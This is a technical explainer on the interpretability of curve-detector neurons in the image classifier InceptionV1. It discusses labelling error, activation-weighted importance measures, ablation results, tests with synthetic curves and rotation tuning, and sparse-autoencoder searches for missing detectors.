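Suppose the activations of the firing crops are exponentially distributed with mean s, and that all crops above 3s, and no others, show a curve. A detector with a threshold of 3s would then be perfect. Now suppose the rater labels all the real curves correctly but mistakes a few non-firing crops for curves.

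| Non-firing crops mislabelled as curves | False curves per 100,000 crops | Real curves per 100,000 crops | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 548 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 89 | 548 | 86% |
| 1% | 890 | 548 | 38% |
| 5% | 4,450 | 548 | 11% |

Even a perfect detector would seem to miss most curves if the human rater had an error rate of 1 percent, which would be very good for a person. Once the error rate passes 0.6 percent, images wrongly labeled as curves outnumber the real curves.

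Small samples make this worse. If a level holds 10 percent of the dataset and the rater has labelled 50 crops from it, one wrong label counts as 200 crops in every 100,000, nearly three times the number with activations above 5s.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The group did not publish one because recall would have depended mainly on cases where the neuron did not fire strongly, and therefore on labelling errors.

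The calculation shows that labelling errors could account for the missing curves, but not that they do. The group attributes the pattern only partly to errors and the rarity of curves. 3b:379 may really fail to respond to many curves. Counting by crop may also add misses, because neighbouring crops overlap almost completely. A curve can be visible in several crops while the neuron fires only for those where it is well placed, and the rest would count as misses.

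### Contribution to expected value

The group also doubted that frequency was the right weight. Most cases are ones in which the neuron outputs zero, and it is unclear how much those matter for understanding what it does. As an alternative, the group multiplied each activation value x by how often it occurs:

contribution to expected value = x · p(x)

The neuron's average activation is the sum of each activation level multiplied by how often it occurs. A level's share of this sum is therefore its share of the neuron's total output to the next layer. Cases where the neuron does not fire contribute nothing, and one case with an activation of 500 contributes as much as five with an activation of 100.

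For an exponential distribution with mean s, the contribution of activations at x to the expected value rises from zero, peaks at x = s and then falls. Activations above a threshold t account for a fraction (1 + t/s) · e^(−t/s) of the expected value.

| Activations above | Share of firings | Share of expected value |
|---|---|---|
| s | 37% | 74% |
| 2s | 14% | 41% |
| 3s | 5% | 20% |
| 5s | 0.7% | 4% |
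| 10s | 0.005% | 0.05% |

Strong activations count for much more by this measure than by frequency. But if the tail is exactly exponential, the 100 strongest crops in the ImageNet training set supply only about 0.001 percent of the neuron's total activation. A researcher who has looked only at these top examples has seen activations that hardly affect the neuron's average output. Activations below 1.7s supply half of the total. Moderate activations deserve the most attention, because those between s and 5s supply about 70 percent of the total.

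### The other 45 percent

The group combined the measure with the hand labels by splitting each activation level's contribution in proportion to the labels at that level. Curves and imperfect curves together made up 55 percent of the expected value of 3b:379. The group considers this consistent with the neuron being a curve detector, and attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

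The figure is in effect a precision in which each firing counts in proportion to its strength. A plain count would probably be less favourable. If the tail is exponential and the share of curves, including imperfect ones, never falls as activation rises, then a 55 percent share of the expected value means that they make up between 22 and 55 percent of firings. The share would be 22 percent if every firing above about 1.5s came from a curve and no weaker one did.

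Labelling errors would have to be common to account for most of the remainder. For the figure to rise from 55 to 90 percent, nearly four fifths of the activation now attributed to other images (35 of the missing 45 points) would have to come from curves that Cammarata overlooked. The group did find subtle curves in many of these images, but "many" could mean much less than four fifths. Correcting any images wrongly labelled as curves would lower the 55 percent, particularly if Cammarata was generous with the label "imperfect curve".

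Misfires are a different sort of explanation, because in a misfire the neuron did respond to something other than a curve. Misfires lower the neuron's precision, but they count as a second function only if the images that cause them have something in common. The 55 percent figure is the same in either case.

### What the measure leaves out

Contribution to expected value measures a neuron's output, which does not necessarily match its effect on the rest of the network. A neuron in the next layer multiplies weak and strong activations by the same weight, so the weight does not change the relative contributions of one neuron's activation levels. If everything after 3b were linear, each level's share of the expected value would also be its share of the average effect on the network's output.

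The later layers are not linear. A neuron whose total input is far below zero stays silent whether 3b:379 adds 50 or nothing, but an input of 800 might make it fire. Strong activations would then have a disproportionately large effect. If the effect grew with the square of the activation, activations above 3s would account for 42 percent of it instead of 20, and those above 5s for 12 percent instead of 4. Weak activations could also matter more than their size suggests, because a later neuron near its threshold may respond to a small input. A later neuron can even respond to the absence of a curve, in which case the inputs that leave 3b:379 silent also matter, though the measure gives them no weight.

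The OpenAI group pointed out that max pooling also favours strong activations. In InceptionV1, a pooling step directly follows 3b and keeps only the largest value in each three-by-three block. If the nine positions fired independently, a barely positive activation would be the largest in its block about 39 percent of the time, and an activation of 3s about 96 percent. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so the real figures differ, but weak activations next to a strong one are lost. The group therefore regarded contribution to expected value as a conservative estimate of how much the strong activations matter.

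Activations are also never negative after ReLU, though they can either raise or lower the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer on 50,000 ImageNet images. They used integrated gradients, which divides the output among the units so that their contributions add up to the total. At every layer they examined, fewer channels contributed substantially than the activations alone would suggest, and a highly active unit could lower the score.

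Melander and colleagues found that in early layers, a channel with large positive contributions at some positions usually had large negative ones at others. The same may be true of a curve detector, so that a curve in one part of the photograph supports the network's answer and a curve elsewhere counts against it. Adding up the detector's activations would not show that these contributions cancel.

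### Which activations change the network's output

Ablation measures importance more directly, by setting a neuron's activations to zero and recording how the output changes. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did this to every channel of ResNet-50, one at a time, using the ImageNet validation images. For each image, they averaged the effects on accuracy and on the training loss, each expressed as a fraction of the model's total. They then ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and measured how much of the channel's total effect came from the highest-ranked images.

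| Images with the highest mean activation | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 4.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 16.5% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 62.1% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

If a channel mattered equally on every image, the top 10 percent of images would account for 10 percent of its effect. The early layers came close to this. In layer 2, the closest match for 3b because both have a 28 by 28 grid of positions, the top 10 percent of images accounted for only a sixth of the effect.

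This is good evidence against explaining a channel by its top images alone, but it reveals less about weak activations than it seems to. The ranking uses each image's mean activation over all positions. At a firing rate of 11 percent, 3b:379 fires at about 86 of the 784 positions in an average photograph, so an image with a middling mean can contain both strong and weak activations. Oikarinen and Weng also summed the sizes of the effects regardless of direction, so small random changes to the loss on thousands of images count as impact. This may make the channel's useful work look more evenly distributed than it is.

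La Rosa and colleagues came closer to testing activation levels. They used their clustering method to divide activations in ResNet-18 into five ranges, then masked one range at a time and counted how many of the network's predictions changed.

| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |
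| Top 0.5% of activations | 12.9% |

Every range affected some predictions, although the weakest activations mattered least. The last row supports the OpenAI group's guess about strong activations. The top half percent of activations changed about as many predictions as whole ranges did, so each must on average have mattered far more than a weak one.

The weakest range is also the hardest to interpret. For 93 percent of the units that La Rosa and colleagues examined, the best description of this range was a generic mixture such as "black or blue or grey". Their method gave the same kind of description for untrained networks. Weak activations can evidently affect the output without matching anything a person can name.

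Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested activation ranges within single language-model neurons in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They recorded a neuron's activations on texts about one concept, such as business news, and defined the concept's range as the mean plus or minus some number of standard deviations. When they suppressed the neuron only inside this range, the model lost much of its ability to recognise the concept. Its performance on other concepts fell by up to 25 percentage points less than when they suppressed the whole neuron, so the activations outside the range had been helping with those concepts.

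That result is a reason not to treat any part of a neuron's range as unimportant, but it does not transfer easily to 3b:379. The neurons that Haider and colleagues studied take positive and negative values with a roughly bell-shaped distribution for each concept, whereas a curve detector's activations have an exponential tail. In GPT-2, the ranges for different concepts overlapped heavily in the early layers and separated only from about the fifth or sixth layer, and a curve detector is early in its network.

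None of these experiments masked the weak activations of a curve detector. A simple test would set activations of 3b:379 below s to zero, leave the rest unchanged, count how many predictions change, and repeat this for each higher level. Dividing each count by the number of activations removed would show whether importance grows in proportion to activation, which is the assumption behind the expected-value measure.

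### Detectors that miss most of what they detect

Even an ideal measure of importance would not settle the question of recall, and low recall is the basis of a wider objection to calling neurons detectors. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied signal detection methods to AlexNet, an older image classifier. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through it, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

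Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of its 60 strongest images showed the same object. That is a test of precision at a very high threshold. Gale and colleagues compared it with measures that use the whole activation range, including recall at perfect precision, which is the share of a class that activates the unit more strongly than any image from another class. They also calculated informedness:

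informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Specificity is the share of images from other classes for which the unit's activation stays below the threshold. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit whose activations are unrelated to the class scores about 0. For each unit, the team chose the class and threshold with the highest score.

Unit fc6.1199 had a recall of only 5 percent for monarch butterflies at a threshold that made it look like an excellent detector of them. Of its 60 strongest images, 59 showed monarchs, but the dataset contained 1,241. The monarchs were spread over the unit's whole activation range, and 72 did not activate it at all. The highest recall at perfect precision in any tested layer was 8 percent, for another unit that responds to monarchs.

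Lowering the threshold for fc6.1199 brought in more monarch butterflies, but also many other images. At its best threshold, the unit had an informedness of 0.82, yet over 99 percent of the images above that threshold were not monarchs. Gale and colleagues call this percentage the false-alarm rate, a term that more often means the share of non-monarch images that pass the threshold. With an informedness of 0.82, that share is at most 18 percent. Both figures can hold because only about one image in 580 is a monarch, so even a modest fraction of the other images can far outnumber the monarchs. The same base-rate problem applies to labelled curves.

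The team then looked at units that a different method had identified as bus detectors, including 25 in a late layer of InceptionV1. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but for each unit, at most 58 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly were buses. So InceptionV1 contains the curve detectors and also units whose status as detectors is doubtful.

### How far the objection applies to curves

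Gale and colleagues measured how well units track object classes, and they accept that their units respond to unknown visual features that are more common in one class than in others. A unit that detected an orange and black wing pattern perfectly would still be a bad monarch detector, because it would miss monarchs photographed with their wings hidden and respond to similar butterflies. The claim about 3b:379 concerns a pattern at a particular place in the image, so a failure to track object classes is not evidence against it.

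The statistical part of the objection does apply to curve detectors. A neuron can have high precision among the images that activate it most strongly and still have very low recall, whether it detects curves or butterflies. Contribution to expected value does not reveal low recall, because a curve that produces zero activation adds nothing to the sum.

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a detector depends partly on how the word is defined. They suggest a moderate standard that requires the unit, at some activation threshold, to catch more than half of its target and have more hits than false alarms. On Cammarata's raw labels, 3b:379 would probably fail because most of the labelled curves activate it weakly or not at all, and a threshold low enough to include them would also include a great many unrelated images.

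The evidence for the missed butterflies is stronger than the evidence for the missed curves. ImageNet's class labels are accurate enough that the 72 of 1,241 butterfly images with no activation are almost certainly real misses. Cammarata's labels come from small samples of very common crops, and a 1 percent labeling error rate could account for most of the curves that were apparently missed.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows why tests need images that leave the neuron silent. If a neuron fires only for pets, the description "animal" fits every image that activates it, so a test with only activating images gives both "animal" and "pet" a perfect score. Revealing the mistake requires images of animals that don't activate the neuron. Of 18 scoring methods, only five detected both descriptions that were too broad and descriptions that were too narrow. One of the five, the correlation between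 the neuron's activation and the presence of the thing described, also has the advantage of needing no activation threshold.

For 3b:379, the negative activations already supply some of this evidence. Curves that face the wrong way inhibit the neuron, which rules out "a curve in any orientation" even though that description fits the strongest images. It is still unclear how many curves with the right orientation fail to make the neuron fire. Relabelling the non-firing crops to find out would be slow, because real curves are rare among them and labelling mistakes are fairly common. It is easier to start from images whose curves have a known position, orientation and radius.

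## Testing a neuron with drawn curves, lines and angles

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and ImageNet has no labels for a curve's position, radius or orientation. The OpenAI group therefore drew its own curves with a program. The program sets each arc's radius and orientation, so no rater has to judge them, and it can change one property while keeping the rest of the image the same. If a neuron doesn't respond to a clear arc in its preferred orientation, a labelling mistake can't be the cause.

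### Drawn shapes in neuroscience

Neuroscientists often use drawn stimuli to find out what a brain cell responds to. Olah and colleagues modelled their experiments on earlier searches for curve-detecting cells. They cite two studies of such cells in macaque monkeys, both in V4, an intermediate area of the visual system.

Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, combined convex and concave pieces of boundary into 366 closed shapes and recorded the responses of 109 cells. Every cell responded to a wide variety of shapes, but the shapes that most excited a given cell usually had the same kind of boundary in the same place. One cell responded strongly to crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged shapes, all of which had a convex projection at the bottom left.

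In *Discrete neural clusters encode orientation, curvature and corners in macaque V4*, Jiang, Li and Tang (2019) first recorded responses to thousands of natural images, then used drawn shapes to check their findings. The cells selective for curves or corners were tuned to the whole feature, and a combination of local orientations did not account for their responses.

Brain cells respond noisily, so Pasupathy and Connor showed most cells every shape five times, which took at least 23 minutes per cell. A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so one showing is enough, and a researcher can run thousands of drawings in minutes.

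### From a drawing to a heatmap

Curve detectors had seemed most sensitive to orientation and curvature in the photographs, so the group made these the two settings of its renderer. Orientation is the direction the arc bulges. Curvature is how quickly a line changes direction along its length. It equals 1/r for an arc of a circle with radius r and zero for a straight line.

For each combination of orientation and curvature, the program draws the curve, runs the image through InceptionV1 and records the neuron's activation. It then plots the activations as a heatmap, with orientation along one axis and curvature along the other.

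*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which applies the same design to neurons that respond where a fine pattern borders a coarse one, points out that varying a second property also helps show whether the result for the first is robust. If the best orientation for 3b:379 shifted whenever the radius changed, it would make little sense to say that the neuron has a preferred orientation.

The curves that excited 3b:379 most had an orientation and curvature similar to those in its feature visualization. This agreement is good evidence because the optimizer behind the feature visualization could have produced any image, not just the curves that the renderer can draw.

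Other researchers have since reused the method. Gorton made the same heatmaps for the curve neurons and for features from a sparse autoencoder. *Curve Circuits* used drawn curves to compare the real neurons with hand-built ones, and the two responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations.

### Twenty-four standard deviations

The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. The unit works as follows:

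score = (activation − mean activation in the dataset) / standard deviation in the dataset

Raw activations have no natural scale, so a value of 1,000 means little on its own. The score measures how unusual a response is compared with the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs. Gorton uses it for the same reason.

A score of 24 would essentially never occur if activations followed a bell curve, but with an exponential tail it is only rare. Suppose again that the neuron fires in 11 percent of cases, with an exponential tail of mean s. Over all cases, the mean is 0.11s and the standard deviation is √(0.22 − 0.11²) · s, or about 0.46s, so a score of 24 corresponds to an activation of about 11s. Roughly one position in 570,000 would exceed that, or about 1,600 positions in the ImageNet training set.

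An arc with no clock hands, numerals or texture therefore excites the neuron about as much as the very strongest photographs do. Its activation is probably still below the training set's maximum, which under the same assumptions would be near 18s, a score of about 39. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested a network with simple shapes and likewise found that, for units tuned to boundary curvature, the best natural images produced larger responses than the drawings.

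### Why the responses form a triangle

On the heatmap, a curve detector's responses form a rough triangle, which is narrow where the curves are almost straight and widens as they tighten. The group attributes the widening to tighter curves containing more orientations.

Take an arc of radius r whose ends are a distance w apart. The two radii to its ends and the straight line between them form a triangle with two equal sides. Cutting this triangle in half gives a right-angled triangle with a hypotenuse of r and a short side of w/2, so half the angle at the centre of the circle is arcsin(w/2r). The full angle is

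θ = 2 arcsin(w / 2r)

The direction of the curve turns by this same angle from one end of the arc to the other.

| Radius, for ends 60 pixels apart | Curvature (per pixel) | Range of directions in the arc |
|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 0.033 | 180° |
| 60 pixels | 0.017 | 60° |
| 120 pixels | 0.008 | 29° |
| 240 pixels | 0.004 | 14° |
| Straight line | 0 | 0° |

For gentle curves, θ is close to w/r radians, so doubling the curvature roughly doubles the range of directions. This gives the triangle nearly straight sides, at least up to a radius of about 60 pixels.

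If a neuron responds to straight lines only within a band of orientations b degrees wide, then as an arc spanning θ degrees rotates, part of it will lie within that band over a range of about b + θ degrees. If b were 20, the range would be 20 degrees for a line, 49 for an arc with a radius of 120 pixels and 80 for one with a radius of 60. This simple model predicts the outline of the triangle but not the strength of the responses inside it, which also depends on how much of the arc lies within the band.

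The triangle helps explain the moderate activations found in photographs. Photographs that excited 3b:379 weakly often showed curves in the right orientation that were too flat, or tight curves that faced well away from the best orientation but still contained a stretch running in the right direction. On the heatmap, both kinds fall in the same region as the strongest responses. A second function would more likely produce a separate patch, although a heatmap of curves could reveal one only if it involved curves.

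### Straight lines and angles

A straight line is a curve of infinite radius, and the curve detectors respond partially to lines in a narrow band of orientations. This explains some of the straight edges among the weakly activating photographs, but it also raises the possibility that the neuron responds to any shape containing a line in the right direction, including curves.

The group tested this idea with angles, which are two straight arms with no smooth curve between them. Angles are at the opposite end of the curvature scale from lines, because their whole change of direction happens at a single point, where the curvature is infinite. To include them, Pasupathy and Connor had to rescale curvature so that straight edges were at 0 and sharp convex angles at 1.

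When the group drew angles across a similar range of settings, the responses fell along two lines on the heatmap. On each line, one arm of the angle aligns with the tangent of the preferred curve. If the directions of the two arms differ by δ, one arm aligns when the angle is rotated δ/2 to one side of the best orientation, and the other aligns when the angle is rotated δ/2 to the other side, so a sharper bend moves the lines further apart. When the bend is slight, both arms nearly align at once. The lines touch there, and the response is strongest because the angle most resembles a curve in the preferred orientation.

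The heatmap also had weaker activations to one side. An arm of the angle runs along the tangent there too, but the half that inhibits the neuron faces outwards instead of inwards.

The group then drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from angles into arcs. The strongest response increased with every step towards a smooth arc, and the space between the two lines filled in until it became the triangle. This follows from the geometry, because an angle contains only two directions and so fits at two separate orientations, while an arc also contains every direction in between.

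### A curve, or the right tangents?

These results rule out the simplest rival explanation, that the neuron needs only one line in the right direction. If that were so, an angle would excite it as much as an arc, but arcs excite it more. Olah and colleagues also report that curve detectors do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

Another possible explanation is that the neuron adds up evidence from short pieces of line, each in the right direction at the right place, without requiring them to join smoothly. A rounder shape has more such pieces, so the neuron's response would also rise as an angle turned into an arc. The weights suggest that the neuron works roughly this way, since they increase its response to lines that match the tangent at each point along the preferred curve.

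Neuroscientists have tested a similar question directly. Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021), in *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, recorded 535 cells in two monkeys and compared smooth curves with segments of a hexagon. These segments have several orientations and look much like curves, but they have corners. Cells that strongly preferred smooth curves responded only weakly to the segments, so having several orientations was not enough. The team measured such preferences with an index equivalent to

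(best response to curves − best response to the other shapes) / (sum of the two)

An index of 0.2 means the best curve produced 1.5 times the response of the best other shape, and 0.33 means twice the response. The preference for curves over corners correlated at 0.72 with the preference for curves over hexagon segments.

The same comparison would be easy to run on 3b:379. A segment with three sides that turns through 60 degrees contains directions 30 degrees apart. If the neuron tolerates an error of 15 degrees either way, the segment would fit at nearly every orientation that an arc does, and the outlines of the two heatmaps could look almost the same. The index would be more informative than the outlines because it compares the strengths of the best responses. Drawing the arc as separate dashes would also test the rival explanation, because it keeps the tangents but removes the continuity.

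Even if the result is clear, "curve detector" and "detector of well-placed tangents" might both be accurate descriptions. Nandy, Sharpee and colleagues found that V4 cells tuned to highly curved shapes prefer different orientations at different points, varying at a fine scale. A cell like that could detect curves by responding to different tangents in different places. For 3b:379, the practical difference is which other shapes excite it, and how strongly.

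### Colour and fill

The group also drew filled shapes and curves in different colours. As the photographs had suggested, such cosmetic changes had little effect on the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues report that the detectors also respond as expected when the background changes.

In photographs, a curve and the change of colour across it nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell which one a neuron is responding to. A thin drawn curve on a plain background has the same colour on both sides, so a strong response to it must be caused by something other than a difference in colour between the two sides.

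The invariance is only approximate, since a difference in colour between the two sides slightly strengthens the response. Someone repeating the test should report how much the peak response changes with colour and fill, as well as whether the peak stays at the same orientation, because a neuron could keep the same preferred orientation while losing a third of its response.

### When tiny changes matter

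The triangles on the heatmap have thin streaks rather than smooth shading. At these streaks, a barely perceptible change in orientation or curvature changes the response by several standard deviations. The group concluded that curve detectors are fragile. It saw the same problem in other families of neurons, as early as the edge detectors in the network's second layer. Because the heatmap varies only orientation and curvature, the group suspected that changing pixels freely would reveal worse cases.

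Several standard deviations is small compared with a peak of 24, but large compared with an ordinary activation. If the tail is exponential, three standard deviations is about 1.4s, which is more than the neuron's average activation when it fires. A photograph with a weak activation might therefore contain a good curve that falls on an unfavourable streak. A single activation doesn't reliably indicate the quality of a curve, even if the average over many curves does.

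Part of the effect could come from how the curves are drawn. A thin arc on a pixel grid has jagged edges, and rotating it slightly changes which pixels are dark. A researcher could measure how much this matters by drawing each curve with smoothed edges, shifting it by fractions of a pixel, and plotting the average response and its spread. Any streaks that remained after averaging would be less likely to come from the rendering.

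Larger shifts are also worth testing. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer feature that detects L-shaped corners but fires only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches the model divides the image into. InceptionV1's filters overlap, so it should be less sensitive to alignment, but neighbouring positions in layer 3b are still 8 pixels apart. Moving the same arc one pixel at a time would show how much the response depends on where the arc falls between those positions.

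### What drawings cannot show

An arc on a plain background is unlike the photographs InceptionV1 was trained on. A high activation on such an image shows that the neuron can respond to a curve, but not how it usually behaves on photographs. The plain background may even raise the activation, since it has none of the clutter that might inhibit the neuron in a photograph.

The same difficulty arose in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016), which compared artificial networks with monkey brains. As a wire-like object turned, most of the brain cells responded with a single narrow peak, while the network units typically had several. The wire was unlike the objects in the networks' training images, so the study repeated the test with a scooter, one of the ImageNet categories. A comparable check for curve detectors would be to draw arcs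 over real photographs and see whether the triangle keeps its shape. A smaller peak would be unsurprising, but a different preferred orientation would be a serious problem.

The range of shapes is a more important limit. The group tested only curves and angles, with straight lines as the limiting case, and acknowledged that it could not systematically draw every possible shape. If Pasupathy and Connor had tested their bottom-left cell only with triangles, for example, they might have called it a triangle detector. Testing a few shapes can show which of them a neuron prefers, but the neuron may respond to something that none of them contains.

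The drawings therefore provide much more evidence about generality than about purity. They show that 3b:379 responds to curves over a wide range of radii and that its partial responses to lines and angles follow a pattern that curve detection would produce. They don't show how it responds to fur, gravel or fabric. Spirals, rings, S-shaped curves, parallel lines and patches of texture would be useful additions, especially any that resemble the unexplained photographs in the lowest positive activation levels.

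A researcher can keep the clutter and texture of real images by rotating photographs that already excite one of the neurons. The researcher then can't control radius or colour, but still knows exactly how far each curve has turned.

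## Measuring orientation tuning across the family

The OpenAI group rotated photographs to measure how sensitive each of the ten curve detectors is to orientation, and to check that the detectors respond to rotated versions of the same thing.

### The joint tuning curve

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes with one property of the stimulus. Neuroscientists routinely plot them, usually for one cell at a time. To make a joint version for the whole family, the group rotated photographs that excite one curve detector and recorded the activations of all ten detectors at each angle.

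Each neuron's responses form a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As the photograph turns and one neuron stops firing, another starts.

InceptionV1's design guarantees that a neuron computes the same function at every position, but it guarantees nothing similar for rotation. The ten neurons came to resemble rotated copies of one another through training alone. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, reports that networks learn many such transformed copies of the same feature, with symmetric weights between them.

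The bumps of the other nine detectors are the most informative part of the plot, because the photographs were chosen without using those neurons. They show that whatever feature excited the chosen detector also excites the others once the photograph is rotated far enough. The plot does not identify that feature, since everything in a photograph rotates together, but the drawn arcs had already shown that a curve is enough to excite the detectors.

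The chosen detector's own bump is likely to look too tall and too narrow. Tiny changes in orientation can move a response by several standard deviations, so some photographs were probably selected because of a chance alignment that a slight rotation destroys. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing photographs with one detector, measuring only the others, and then repeating the process with a different detector.

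Rotation can also create false results. Turning a 91-pixel crop by 45 degrees leaves blank corners, whose long straight borders might excite or inhibit a curve detector. Rotating the photograph before cropping it avoids this, provided the original contains a patch at least 129 pixels wide around the same centre. The centre of rotation also has to match the centre of the neuron's field of view, or the curve will shift as well as turn. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) handled both problems by using only positions inside a circular area and finding the matching position in each rotated image.

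Gorton's experiment also shows why the rotation should cover a full circle. An arc, unlike a straight line, looks different after half a turn. Gorton trained a model related to the sparse autoencoder to predict, from an unrotated photograph alone, layer 3b's activations for 16 rotations of the photograph and their mirror images. The curve features it learned repeated only after 360 degrees, while a line feature repeated after 180. A neuron that responded only to the line's direction would therefore have two equal bumps in its response, half a turn apart.

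### Tilted curves and poor curves

The bumps show that a moderate activation can have more than one cause. Suppose that each bump is Gaussian with a width of 20 degrees, a figure chosen for illustration. A curve δ degrees from the preferred orientation then produces

activation = q · A · e^(−δ² / (2 · 20²))

Here A is the activation for a perfect curve at the preferred orientation, and q is the quality of the curve, from 0 to 1. A perfect curve gives 88 percent of A when it is 10 degrees off, 61 percent at 20 degrees and 14 percent at 40. A curve with a quality of 0.61 at the preferred orientation also gives 61 percent, so the activation of 3b:379 alone can't distinguish it from a perfect curve that is 20 degrees off.

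The neighbouring detectors can separate them. If the ten detectors' preferred orientations were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and the detectors would respond as follows.

| Curve | Neighbour at −36° | Detector at 0° | Neighbour at 36° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, turned to −20° | 73% | 61% | 2% |
| Poorer, at 0° | 12% | 61% | 12% |
| Perfect, turned to 20° | 2% | 61% | 73% |

Dividing one detector's activation by another's removes the quality of the curve. For detectors with preferred orientations μ₁ and μ₂ and a curve at orientation θ,

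a₁ / a₂ = e^(((θ − μ₂)² − (θ − μ₁)²) / (2 · 20²))

Both q and A cancel, which leaves only the angle. With preferred orientations of 0 and 36 degrees, solving for the angle gives

θ = 18 − 11.1 · ln(a₁ / a₂)

The perfect curve at 20 degrees has a ratio of 0.84, and the poorer curve at 0 degrees has a ratio of 5.1. The formula returns the correct angle for each ratio. Given the angle, the activation of either detector gives the quality.

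Real detectors will follow this only roughly. The cancellation requires a poor curve to weaken every detector's response by the same factor, but a neuron's bias adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If a negative bias took 10 percent of the peak from every response, the poorer curve would give 2, 51 and 2 percent. The ratio to one neighbour would then place the curve at −18 degrees, and the ratio to the other at 18. The balance between the two neighbours would still correctly give zero degrees, so using both is safer. Defects of shape cause other errors. A flat curve excites a detector over a narrower band of orientations than a round one, and an angle has two best orientations instead of one.

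Even a rough version would help classify the weak activations of 3b:379. A researcher could take the crops from its lowest positive activation levels and record the other nine detectors at the same position. A strongly active neighbour would suggest a tilted curve. Weak, balanced activity in the neighbours on both sides would suggest a flawed curve in the right orientation, and activity in most of the family would suggest a ring or a texture. This would sort thousands of crops without anyone judging orientation by eye. It could not prove that a curve is present, because fur with a clear direction might excite neighbouring detectors in the same pattern.

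### Radial tuning curves and echoes

The group also wanted to compare curve detectors in different layers, so they used a more compact plot called a radial tuning curve. The direction from the centre shows the orientation of a drawn curve, and the distance from the centre shows the neuron's activation. A detector with one preferred orientation appears as a single lobe, and a complete family appears as a ring of lobes pointing in all directions.

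InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and their plots differ.

| Layer | Neurons | Response to drawn curves |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Detectors of small nested curves, and of lines with shorter lines sticking out at right angles | One main range of orientations and a weak range on the opposite side |
| 3a | Curve detectors much like those in 3b | Also a weak range on the opposite side |
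| 3b | The ten curve detectors | One range each, with nothing on the opposite side |
| 4a | Several detectors that seem to respond to particular objects | Sometimes several separate ranges |

The group calls the weak responses 180 degrees away "echoes". Geometry may explain part of the difference between layers. A neuron in conv2d2 has a field of view 19 pixels wide. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels deviates from a straight line by less than one pixel over that distance, so rotating it 180 degrees hardly changes the image. A neuron in 3b has a field of view 91 pixels wide, over which the same arc deviates by 21 pixels, so the two directions are easy to tell apart.

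Because of an echo, a sample of weakly activating images in conv2d2 or 3a might include well-formed curves that face the wrong way. In 3b, such curves appear among the negative pre-activations instead.

The radial plot can also mislead. The group considers neuron 4a:406 a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, because photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. On the plot, it looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with unexplained extra responses at two other angles. Those extra responses have a common cause that drawings of single arcs did not reveal.

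### Gaps and double curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in 3b do not cover all orientations evenly. Their circular tuning plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where none of the neurons responds strongly.

With even spacing, every curve is within 18 degrees of some detector's preferred orientation, so under the illustrative Gaussian a perfect curve always activates at least one detector to 67 percent or more of its peak. If one detector were missing, a perfect curve in the middle of the 72-degree gap would be 36 degrees from the nearest two and activate each to only 20 percent, so the whole family would respond to it as weakly as to a poor curve.

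Other neurons in the same layer, which the group calls double curve detectors, partly explain the gaps. Each responds to curves in two very different orientations, and some of those orientations fall in the gaps. The neuron's activation does not indicate which of the two curves is present, so later layers would have to determine that from other neurons.

### Looking for the missing detectors

A double curve detector is what we would expect if the network stored two features in one neuron. Researchers call this superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons. If 3b did this with curves, examining its neurons one at a time would miss some curve detectors.

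Gorton looked for them with sparse autoencoders in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Each one approximates the list of activations x at one image position as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, a fixed pattern across the neurons, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature at the position. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, and this penalty pushes most of them to zero.

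For 3b, Gorton used only the branch with five-by-five filters and gave the autoencoder eight features for every neuron. The autoencoder trained on 5 billion sets of activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton chose positions with a probability proportional to the size of their activations. This saved computing time, but the autoencoder learned less about weakly active positions than about strongly active ones.

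Gorton then applied the earlier checks to the features instead of the neurons, using drawn curves and photographs from ten activation intervals. Some features closely matched the curve neurons the OpenAI group had described, and others filled several of the gaps.

The double curve detector 3b:359 gave a more detailed test. The three features that weighed most heavily on it were a curve detector for each of its two orientations and a double curve detector. Gorton suspected the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature strength. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

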